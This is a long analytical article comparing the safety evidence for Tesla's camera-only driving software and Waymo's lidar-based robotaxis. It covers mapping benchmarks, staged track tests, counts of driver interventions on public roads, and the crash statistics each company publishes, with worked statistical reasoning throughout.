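Online mapping gets much worse further from the car. After long training, MapTR scored 58.7 when the test area reached 30 metres ahead and behind, and 39.1 when it reached 60 metres. The larger area includes the smaller one, so the network must do much worse in the outer part. At 45 mph a car covers 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, and the car in the earlier example needed about 100 metres to stop comfortably. The standard 30-metre test therefore covers only the nearest part of the road a driver has to consider.

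Accuracy falls less with distance when a network uses stored information. Yin and colleagues measured how well the road markings drawn by each network overlapped with the true ones. When the test area doubled in length and width, the score of a network with cameras and lidar fell from 47.9 to 32.6, while that of their own network, which uses satellite images and a navigation map, fell from 54.0 to 43.4.

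SatMap led the next-best network by 10.1 points in sunny scenes but by only 1.8 in rainy ones, where it scored 56.2. Its lead may have shrunk in rain because it combines features from satellite images with features from camera images, which were blurred and spotted by the rain.

Hao and colleagues also removed one camera at a time, which shows the effect of a completely blocked view. MapTR's score fell by 4 to 7 points without a side camera and by 22 points without the rear camera, a bigger drop than without the front one. This is probably because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider field of view than the others.

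### Training and test roads that overlap

Most of these mapping scores overestimate how well a network would do on a new road. In 2024 researchers found that the standard datasets used different recordings of many of the same roads for training and testing. A network could score well by recognising a junction and recalling its layout, which is close to what a car does with a prebuilt HD map. So the tests partly measured memory, though they were meant to measure how well a car can do without a map.

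Scores fall sharply when researchers test networks on roads that were not used in training. SDTagNet, which uses cameras and a navigation map, scored 58.3 on the standard data in Yin and colleagues' comparison, but 25.8 on separate roads in *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026). A network that uses cameras and satellite images fell from 52.6 to 27.0. The figures come from different papers, so differences in training may explain part of the drop.

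The golf-cart study found a similar drop on new roads. Its network scored 48.8 on nuScenes, the dataset it was trained on, but 14.8 on another public dataset and 13.0 on the campus. After training on campus data it reached 56.9, but the study had split the campus recordings at random into training and test sets. The recordings contained 2,114 labelled moments from about 3,300 metres of road, or one every 1.6 metres on average, so most test images probably had a near-identical training image.

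Other benchmarks have the same problem. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026), in *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, found that 44 of the 50 test frames in a 2026 competition were also in the released training and validation data, with their labels. Their detector scored 85, and the score rose to 99 when they replaced its output on those 44 frames with the released labels. They did this as a check and kept the result off the leaderboard.

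Kim and colleagues give current scores on separated nuScenes roads.

| Inputs | Network | Up to 30 m ahead | Up to 50 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, with memory of recent images | MapTracker | 40.3 | 36.2 |
| Cameras and lidar | DAMap | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| Cameras and navigation map | SDTagNet | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Cameras and satellite images | ReSMap | 54.9 | 54.7 |

The DAMap and SDTagNet networks were trained less for the longer range, which may explain part of their drop. A camera-only network with a memory did about as well as one with lidar and no memory. ReSMap did best, but much of its lead came from pedestrian crossings, which are easy to see from above. On lane dividers it scored only 36.6, compared with 30.0 for MapTracker.

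Lidar's benefit is clearer when cameras fail. When Kim and colleagues blanked out the three front cameras, MapTracker's score fell by 73 per cent, from 40.3 to 10.8. The score of MapTRv2, a network that uses cameras and lidar, fell by only 19 per cent, from 36.6 to 29.5. With all six cameras blank, MapTracker scored 0.1 and ReSMap 32.9. This difference doesn't appear in an ordinary benchmark average because all the cameras are working.

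### From better maps to better driving

These mapping scores measure the quality of the map, not the driving. A more direct test would run the same planner with a true HD map, an inferred map and no map, in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. Replaying recorded traffic would not be enough, because recorded cars do not respond to the simulated car. *SatMap*, *Driver2Map* and *ReSMap* do not report such a comparison.

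Without that test, it is unclear how much an inferred map's errors matter. A car redraws the map many times a second, so it may correct a distant line as it approaches, but it has little time to correct a missing road edge close by. Deliberate interference is another risk. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed that changes to a road's appearance can mislead online mapping and the planner that relies on it.

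Planning benchmarks more often compare sensors. In *MOJITO* (2026), a planner using only cameras scored 86.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which rates short planned paths for safety, comfort and progress. The researchers call this competitive. But NAVSIM does not let other road users react to the planned path, so the score provides little evidence of what would happen after a mistake.

### Why scores do not translate into crash rates

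None of these experiments tests the software that Tesla or Waymo uses. The nuScenes dataset was recorded with a lidar that has only 32 beams and cameras that capture about 1.4 million pixels per image, compared with about 5 million in current Teslas and 17 million in Waymo's newest cameras. It contains about five and a half hours of driving, and both companies can train on far more. Their systems should do much better than these networks, but the benchmarks cannot show whether the gap between cameras and lidar would shrink or grow with better sensors and more data.

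Detection scores also give equal weight to a parked car behind a fence and a car pulling out in front. They measure detection at single moments, whereas a moving car has many chances to detect the same object. If the detectors in Cao and colleagues' study missed 5.2 per cent of nearby objects at random, they would miss the same object three times in a row only about once in 7,000 times. If the cause is a dark coat or an unusual shape, they may miss it every time. A single score cannot distinguish random misses from repeated ones.

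The test set is also far too short to measure rare failures. Its 150 scenes total 50 minutes of driving. By the formula used earlier for Tesla's unsupervised miles, a developer needs about 3 million miles without a failure to show a rate below one per million miles.

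## Track and road tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test the software that carmakers sell by getting a car and driving it, whereas laboratory benchmarks do not run that software. This works for Tesla, but Waymo does not sell its cars, and outsiders can only ride in them as passengers.

### Mark Rober's fog, water and painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, released a video comparing a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot with a Lexus that had a Luminar lidar in six tests. According to The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober*, the Tesla coped with blinding lights but not with fog or heavy artificial rain, which hid a child-sized dummy. In the last test it drove without slowing through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Lexus avoided a collision every time.

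Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points out that the footage shows Rober engaging Autopilot at about 40 mph, although some Tesla supporters claimed it had been off. The article adds that Autopilot switched itself off a fraction of a second before the impact. By then the car could not have stopped in time, because half a second before impact at 40 mph it was 9 metres from the wall, and full braking would have needed about 23 metres. The car's separate emergency braking system did not act either.

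A YouTuber also alleged that Luminar had paid Rober, and Rober then posted raw footage of the wall test, Futurism reported. Whether or not the allegation is true, Luminar had equipped the Lexus, so the car's performance is weak evidence of how the lidar-equipped cars that people can buy would perform.

The most serious objection to Rober's test is that he used Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance behind the car in front, and not the more advanced FSD. Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the wall test with FSD later that month. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes several runs with each of two Teslas on a closed course, and CBT News reports the software versions.

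| Tester | Car | Software | Stopped for the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | No |
| Paul | Model Y, Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | No; the driver braked each time |
| Paul | Cybertruck, Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Yes, every time |

Paul changed the car, cameras, computer and software together, so his runs do not show which change made the difference. Cameras can in principle detect a painted wall by how much it grows in the image as the car approaches. If the wall is 50 metres ahead, everything painted on it looks a quarter larger after the car drives 10 metres (50 ÷ 40), whereas a real hill a kilometre away would look only 1 per cent larger. Even the older cameras could register a difference that large, so the older software probably did not use it.

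Carscoops noted that Paul did not test FSD with a dummy or in rain. Those tests would have been more useful, since drivers encounter fog and rain but not painted walls. Crashes in poor visibility had already prompted an investigation of FSD in October 2024, which NHTSA describes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

### Dongchedi's staged hazards

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car website, published a much larger test. It closed a highway and ran 36 cars through up to six staged hazards with their driver-assistance systems on. The hazards included a stopped car revealed when the vehicle in front changed lanes, roadworks at night with a lorry partly in the lane, and a boar running across the road. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 highway runs. Some cars skipped hazards because they had been damaged in earlier runs,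 and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand for some of the harder hazards, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025).

Tesla did best. ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025) reports that a 2023 Model 3 and a 2023 Model X each passed five of the six tests, while models from Nio, XPeng, Li Auto and Huawei's partner brands passed only three. Fifteen models passed none. A Leapmotor C10 equipped with lidar drove into the back of a lorry at night, and the camera-only Model X was the only car to avoid the boar.

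Many cars failed because of what they did after detecting the hazard. They swerved towards an occupied lane before braking, and lost the time they needed to stop. Dongchedi's driver also often said that the cars followed the vehicle in front too closely. Lidar cannot correct either mistake. The results therefore show that good software with cameras can beat worse software with lidar, but not whether Tesla's software would have done better if it had also used lidar.

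Dongchedi then tested 26 cars in nine city scenarios, including children running into the road and a scooter changing lanes. The Model X passed eight. The Model 3 passed five, fewer than several rivals, including a Toyota bZ3X that passed seven. Averaged by brand, Huawei-equipped Aito and Avatr cars did about as well as Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. All the city runs took place in daylight, and neither test included heavy rain or fog, where lidar and radar should help most.

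The test's rules also drew objections. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each car had one attempt at each scenario, and that critics alleged human interference and blocked sensors in some runs. Dongchedi replied that the results applied only to those scenarios and were not a ranking. Dongchedi does not seem to have kept strictly to one attempt, since the Model 3 got a second try at the roundabout after driving into a bicycle lane. Electrek does not list the roundabout among the car's four failures.

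Single attempts leave a lot to luck. A car with a two-in-three chance of passing any scenario would pass five or six out of six about 35 per cent of the time, and three or fewer about 32 per cent of the time. The same car could therefore finish near the top one day and in the middle the next. Dongchedi's results vary in this way. Aito's most advanced model, the M9, failed the roadworks scenario with the lorry, while the cheaper M7 passed it.

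Tesla's lead over the average car is much less likely to be luck than its lead over the best of its rivals. The average pass rate across all the scenarios was about 36 per cent. If every scenario had been that hard, two average cars would together have passed at least 10 of 12 highway scenarios only about once in 900 tries.

TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) reported that Elon Musk shared the result and said Tesla had achieved it without local training data, which it lacked because of laws on exporting data. If so, the highway test is some evidence that Tesla's software can drive in places far from where its training data was collected. The bicycle lane suggests that the software still had trouble with unfamiliar road markings.

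### AMCI Testing's intervention counts

AMCI Testing, an American firm that evaluates cars, drove FSD on public roads without staging hazards. AMCI Testing (2024) reported that its drivers covered more than 1,000 miles of city streets, rural highways, mountain roads and freeways with versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3, and intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. Its drivers take over only when the software puts the occupants, other motorists or the public at risk, according to *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards*.

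AMCI then drove a 2024 Model 3 with version 12.5.4 in New York and intervened about once every 11 miles. It presented this as a worse result, but the difference could be due to chance, because the earlier 75 interventions in 1,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 11 miles to one every 17.

The errors themselves are more informative than the small change in the rate. AMCI Testing's *Latest hardware and software are still suspect with excessive interventions* (2024) lists these among others:

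- The car turned right on a red light, which is illegal in New York.
- It ran stop signs at the ends of motorway entrance ramps.
- It tried to make U-turns from the wrong one of two turning lanes.
- It braked from 40 to 15 mph in tunnels after losing its satellite signal.
- It did not brake for a teenager who ran out from between parked cars.

Lidar would have done little about the first three, but an HD map could have helped with all three and with localization in the tunnels. A map would not have helped in the teenager's case.

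The count also depends on AMCI's judgement of risk. Drivers who logged their own trips with version 12.5.1 reported 174 miles between critical disengagements, according to Electrek, about 13 times AMCI's figure. Those drivers chose their own roads and decided which disengagements were critical. AMCI has called for a common definition of an intervention.

AMCI drove another 1,000 miles for an evaluation published in August 2026, when version 14 was Tesla's current software. Cannon (2026), in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*, reports that AMCI found dramatic improvements in how FSD controls the car. But FSD still often chose the wrong route or lane, and AMCI did not consider it proven in severe weather. Tesla's larger networks seem to have improved control more than navigation, where stored information about roads would help most.

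AMCI also warned in 2024 and 2026 that smooth driving makes people less attentive. If AMCI is right, drivers catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as the software gets better, so safety improves less than the error rate does.

### Official driver-assistance tests

In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass its new driver-assistance benchmark. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, the result covers 2026 cars built on or after 12 November 2025. They passed four new tests:

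- automatic emergency braking for pedestrians
- lane-keeping assistance
- blind-spot warning
- blind-spot intervention, in which the car itself acts to prevent a collision with a vehicle in the blind spot

They also passed the four older tests, which cover warnings of a collision ahead, automatic braking before a crash, extra braking force when the driver brakes too gently, and warnings when the car leaves its lane.

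None of these tests involves FSD. They do not require a car to follow a route, obey a traffic light or cross a junction, and a human drives throughout. Being first to pass is also weak evidence of how Tesla compares with its rivals. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests* notes that the government had postponed the full programme by a year after carmakers asked for more time, so most carmakers had not yet submitted cars. Dozens of models already have similar features.

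The benchmark does show that cameras are enough for these basic tasks, and a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, supports this. The institute's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) gives the redesigned Model Y good ratings in every category, including avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles.

But such tests may be too easy to reveal what lidar adds. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, scored the Volvo EX90, which had a lidar, very similarly to the Polestar 3, which it had tested without one. It said the lidar played no part in the Volvo's score.

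Electrek reported that cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier emergency-braking tests tended to do worse when their driver-assistance systems were in control. A Xiaomi SU7 indicated that it had begun emergency braking, briefly stopped slowing, then braked again and crashed.

### Tesla and Waymo on the same route

In a video described by Notebookcheck, a Tesla with FSD 13.2 and a Waymo drove to the same destination. The Tesla took 15 minutes and 40 seconds, while the Waymo took 43 minutes and had more awkward moments. The difference matters to a passenger, but a short trip time is not evidence of safety. Waymo did not yet take paying passengers on freeways, so the two cars may have taken different roads.

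Reid (2025), in *Tesla Robotaxi goes head-to-head with Waymo in race across San Francisco*, described a similar race between the two companies' taxi services and found large differences in price. Business News Orange County (2025) republished a comparison of several rides in Austin that July. It noted that Tesla's robotaxis had self-cleaning cameras and a link to remote operators, so riding in one is not quite the same as testing a customer's car.

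Such rides would rarely reveal differences in safety. Notebookcheck reports that Waymo goes 17,000 miles between interventions. At that rate, a five-mile trip would include an intervention about once in 3,400 trips. A Tesla that needed help ten times as often would still finish 339 out of 340 trips without it. After a handful of rides, a reviewer will usually have seen both cars drive acceptably and will end up comparing comfort and speed.

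A single serious mistake on a ride can still be useful. NHTSA cited a May 2025 Business Insider comparison of Tesla and Waymo, among other media reports, when it opened an investigation of FSD.

### From one failure to a failure rate

A single failure on video proves that a car can fail in that way. Working out how often it would crash takes two numbers:

crashes per mile = hazards per mile × share of those hazards that end in a crash

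Staged tests provide evidence about how often a car fails in a given situation, but not about how often it meets that situation on the road. Suppose a car always hits a boar but meets one every 200,000 miles, and crashes at a difficult roundabout once in 50 times but meets one every 1,000 miles. It will crash at a roundabout every 50,000 miles, four times as often as it hits a boar, though it would probably pass a roundabout test and would certainly fail one with a boar.

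A tester would need about 150 attempts at the roundabout to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a failure, but Dongchedi made one attempt per scenario. AMCI also described on-road failures that a single attempt could miss. In 2024, FSD handled a junction correctly many times and then failed there for no apparent reason.

Formal protocols that require repeated attempts can still hide rare failures. The *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), from the Southeast Asian car-safety programme ASEAN NCAP, scores each encounter with a given road situation separately, discards the lowest 10 per cent of the scores and averages the rest. If a car failed at a roundabout in 3 of 150 attempts, the protocol would discard all three failures along with 12 successes. The car could get full marks unless the failures involved a listed offence, such as speeding.

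Testers also have little time to repeat their runs before the software changes. AMCI's two reports in 2024 appeared 16 days apart and covered three versions of FSD. Its August 2026 evaluation came about three months before version 15 reached its first customers. CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026) covers three months of driving with version 14, but by only one driver in one car.

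A 1,000-mile test also becomes less informative as the software improves. AMCI could measure an intervention rate in 2024 because FSD needed help so often. Electrek estimates that version 15 drives 50,000 miles between critical interventions. By the formula used earlier for Tesla's unsupervised miles, AMCI would have to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical intervention to confirm that estimate.

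## The safety statistics that Waymo and Tesla publish

Waymo and Tesla have the mileage that outside testers lack, and both publish comparisons between their cars and human drivers. Tesla's main report covers FSD (Supervised), and in October 2026 the company published its first robotaxi report.

### How to compare crash rates

Comparing automated cars with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles, for example, has a rate of 2 per million miles, which is 50 per cent lower than a human rate of 4 per million.

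Deciding which crashes to count is difficult. Robotaxi companies have had to report even tiny bumps to NHTSA. In 41 per cent of the crashes that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People seldom call the police about such minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of crashes that injure someone.

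Analysts therefore compare crashes that both sources are likely to record, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. They can also correct the human crash rate for unreported crashes. If the police hear of only 68 injury crashes in every 100, dividing the police count by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47 per cent.

The human crash rate used for comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

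Finally, the miles being compared should come from similar places. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average 5. A fleet with 1 crash per million miles would have a crash rate 64 per cent below the human average for the city, but 80 per cent below the human average for its own mix of streets.

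Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there. It excludes motorways because its cars have driven few miles on them.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the approximate number of crashes behind each published reduction. The 95 per cent intervals use the standard Poisson method for counts of rare events and treat the human crash rate as exact.

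| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

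These differences are large and not due to chance. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved, including people in other cars.

The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. But Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half of its total, compared with 169 for human drivers. In many of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, because Waymo's airbags deployed in only about 13 of the 80 airbag crashes, and in a rear-end collision the airbags usually deploy in the car behind. These totals don't show whether the Waymo had braked unexpectedly.

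The serious-injury figure needs more care because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

Results from a single city can be misleading. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. Average human drivers would have had none over that distance about 15 per cent of the time.

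Waymo also pools every mile since its driverless service began, so its statistics mix results from old and new software. Waymo (2026) reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes through March, after about 220 million miles, and the figure through June is the same. Allowing for rounding, the reduction for April to June alone must have been between about 80 and 85 per cent, so the pooled figure does not hide a recent deterioration.

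### Objections to Waymo's benchmark

Leaving out San Francisco lowers Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 73 per cent. Waymo's adjusted human benchmark in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers across all five cities, so if its benchmark is too high, the overall reduction is also too high.

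The correction for unreported crashes matters about as much. Waymo applies NHTSA's national estimate, though it acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Others object that Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and those in old cars. Suppose impaired and distracted driving made up a tenth of all miles and half of injury crashes (invented figures). The remaining drivers would crash at 56 per cent of the average rate, and Waymo's crash rate would be 68 per cent lower than theirs, rather than the 82 per cent lower it is against the average. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect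 on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, objects that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human trip, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo's adjustment for location only partly addresses this objection, because it does not account for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's relative safety if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

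A robotaxi also has no driver to injure, and sometimes drives empty. But Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82 per cent, so empty seats cannot explain much of the reduction in injuries.

Crash rates leave out other harms. Drawing on their work on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a trip can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

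### Journal papers, insurance claims and an independent count

Waymo's researchers set out the method in three papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One establishes the human benchmarks, and the others apply them to Waymo's first 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles. The 56.7-million-mile study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 96 per cent fewer at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The journal's reviewers examined the method and the results in these papers, but Waymo updates the current figures itself.

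Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Against only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, which weakens the objection that Waymo benefits mainly from having new cars.

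The insurance studies are not fully independent, however. Three of the six authors of the 3.8-million-mile paper also wrote Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own count from the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles.

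By the same Poisson method, the IIHS result has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep. But human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over those miles, so the rates would be equal only if IIHS had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes.

IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Its results for individual cities were further from Waymo's. It found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco and, in a small sample from Austin, a rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The San Francisco figure includes crashes that only damaged property and runs to the end of 2024, so it does not contradict Waymo's 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there. Still, it is a reason for some caution about the San Francisco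 benchmark.

Both counts depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 per cent, its reduction in injury crashes would be 80 per cent instead of 82. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they did not publish their driverless miles.

### Tesla's report on supervised driving

Until autumn 2025, Tesla's quarterly safety report gave the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot. In the third quarter of 2024, that distance was 7.08 million miles, compared with 1.29 million for Teslas without Autopilot and about 670,000 for all American vehicles, according to Teslarati. Fortune (2026) reported that the Autopilot figure had fallen to 6.36 million miles a year later.

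People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the national figure covers every kind of road. Even Teslas driven without Autopilot went almost twice as far between crashes as the average vehicle. The automation was off in those cars, so newer cars, different drivers or a narrower definition of a crash must explain that gap.

Tesla changed its method in November 2025. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, the new report put FSD (Supervised) at about 5 million miles between major collisions. It also counted crashes in which the driver or the system had switched FSD off shortly before impact. Tesla updates the figures every quarter as a rolling twelve-month total, so they respond slowly to change. If the crash rate doubled in one quarter and the miles stayed level, the published rate would rise by only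 25%.

The report gives no injury rates, because Tesla collects the data automatically from its cars and uses airbag deployment as a measure of severity. Airbag deployment is a less reliable measure for people outside the car, since hitting a pedestrian may not set off an airbag. In Waymo's benchmark, crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists make up about a fifth of all injury crashes.

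By late 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, Motorhead notes. That ratio depends heavily on the figure for human drivers, which Tesla calculates by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Counting vehicles instead of crashes is correct, but the two counts still do not match. Tesla's cars can report only their own airbag deployments, whereas the national count includes vehicles that drove away without deploying an airbag.

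Waymo's benchmarks give a rough idea of how much this matters. Per million miles, human drivers in its cities have 1.61 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys and 1.06 in which their own does. If the same ratio applied to Tesla's comparison, the human rate would be about 50 per cent too high, and correcting it would reduce a ninefold advantage to sixfold. Accounting for tow-away crashes in which no airbag deployed would reduce it further.

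The national data also do not separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars. If these cars crashed 0.4 times per million miles overall, 0.2 times on highways and 0.6 times elsewhere, Tesla would assume that the average American vehicle crashes at half its overall rate on highways and at one and a half times that rate elsewhere. This is reasonable only if other Americans' crashes and miles divide between road types as those of Tesla owners do. Tesla uses the same approach to estimate minor collisions, and acknowledges that its assumptions could push the average up or down.

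The mix of roads cannot explain a ninefold gap by itself. With the same invented rates, drivers who did 70 per cent of their miles off the highway would have 0.48 crashes per million miles, and those who did 42 per cent off it, as FSD users do, would have 0.37, a difference of less than a quarter. Newer cars probably account for a similar amount, since the Swiss Re results imply that recent models have 15 to 20 per cent fewer claims than the average vehicle.

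Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the most direct comparison for FSD. The cars are similar and record collisions in the same way, which avoids most of the problems with the national average. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Suppose a tenth of all miles are hard, because of heavy rain or confusing roadworks, and produce 2 crashes per million miles, while the rest produce 0.2, whether a person or FSD is driving. If drivers used FSD for half of all miles but never for the hard ones, FSD would have 0.2 crashes per million miles and manual driving 0.56, so FSD would look almost three times as safe. Attributing crashes soon after FSD switches off to FSD does not solve this, because a careful driver may take over minutes before the difficult stretch.

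The attentive driver matters more than any of this for judging the software. Electrek's estimate for the version of FSD before version 15 implies about 2,000 miles between critical interventions. At 5 million miles between major collisions, drivers would have stepped in about 2,500 times per collision. Most interventions probably prevented something minor or nothing. But if only 1 in 100 prevented a major collision, the software alone would have had one about every 200,000 miles, roughly 25 times as often as the software and driver together.

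Tesla's figures are reasonable evidence that drivers who supervise FSD do not crash more than other drivers, at least where they choose to use it.

Motorhead also argues that Tesla's reports show FSD getting worse. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 per cent in the November 2025 report to 42 per cent in October 2026, which would raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed. With the invented road rates above, this shift would raise the crash rate by about 7 per cent, so a much larger rise would need another explanation.

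### Tesla's first robotaxi report

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California by 18 October. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

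No events in 3.1 million miles does not mean a rate of zero. If crashes happen independently and human drivers would have had *E* of them, a fleet that crashes at *r* times the human rate has no crashes with probability:

e^(−*r* × *E*)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives *r* × *E* = 3, so at 95 per cent confidence the highest rate consistent with a clean record is 3 ÷ *E* times the human rate. The earlier "3 × *M* miles" formula for Tesla's unsupervised miles is the same rule.

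| Event | Expected of human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Highest robotaxi rate consistent with none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9 | One-third of the human rate |
| Airbag deployment | 4 | Three-quarters of the human rate |
| Death | About 0.04 | 75 times the human rate |

If Tesla's counts and estimates are right, its robotaxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The lack of airbag deployments is weaker evidence that the robotaxis are safer, since average drivers would have had about a 1 in 55 chance of having none over the same distance. The lack of deaths is uninformative, because almost any fleet would have had none over that distance.

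The absence of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is also weak evidence of safety. At the rates in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would be expected to injure pedestrians or cyclists in about 1.8 crashes over 3.1 million miles, and would have no such crash over that distance about one time in six.

Tesla's estimates of human crash rates look reasonable. They are about 2.9 injury crashes and 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles, somewhat below Waymo's human benchmarks of 3.77 and 1.61, so Tesla has not chosen unusually dangerous drivers for its comparison.

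Tesla's clean record over 3.1 million miles does not show that its robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average about two over that distance, but would have none about one time in eight. Airbag crashes are rarer, so a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have none about 40 per cent of the time.

There is reason to doubt the inputs. Crash reports to NHTSA list a driverless Tesla crash that happened by the end of September and put someone in hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no injuries". If that crash belongs in the count, the upper bound on the injury rate rises from a third of the human rate to about half.

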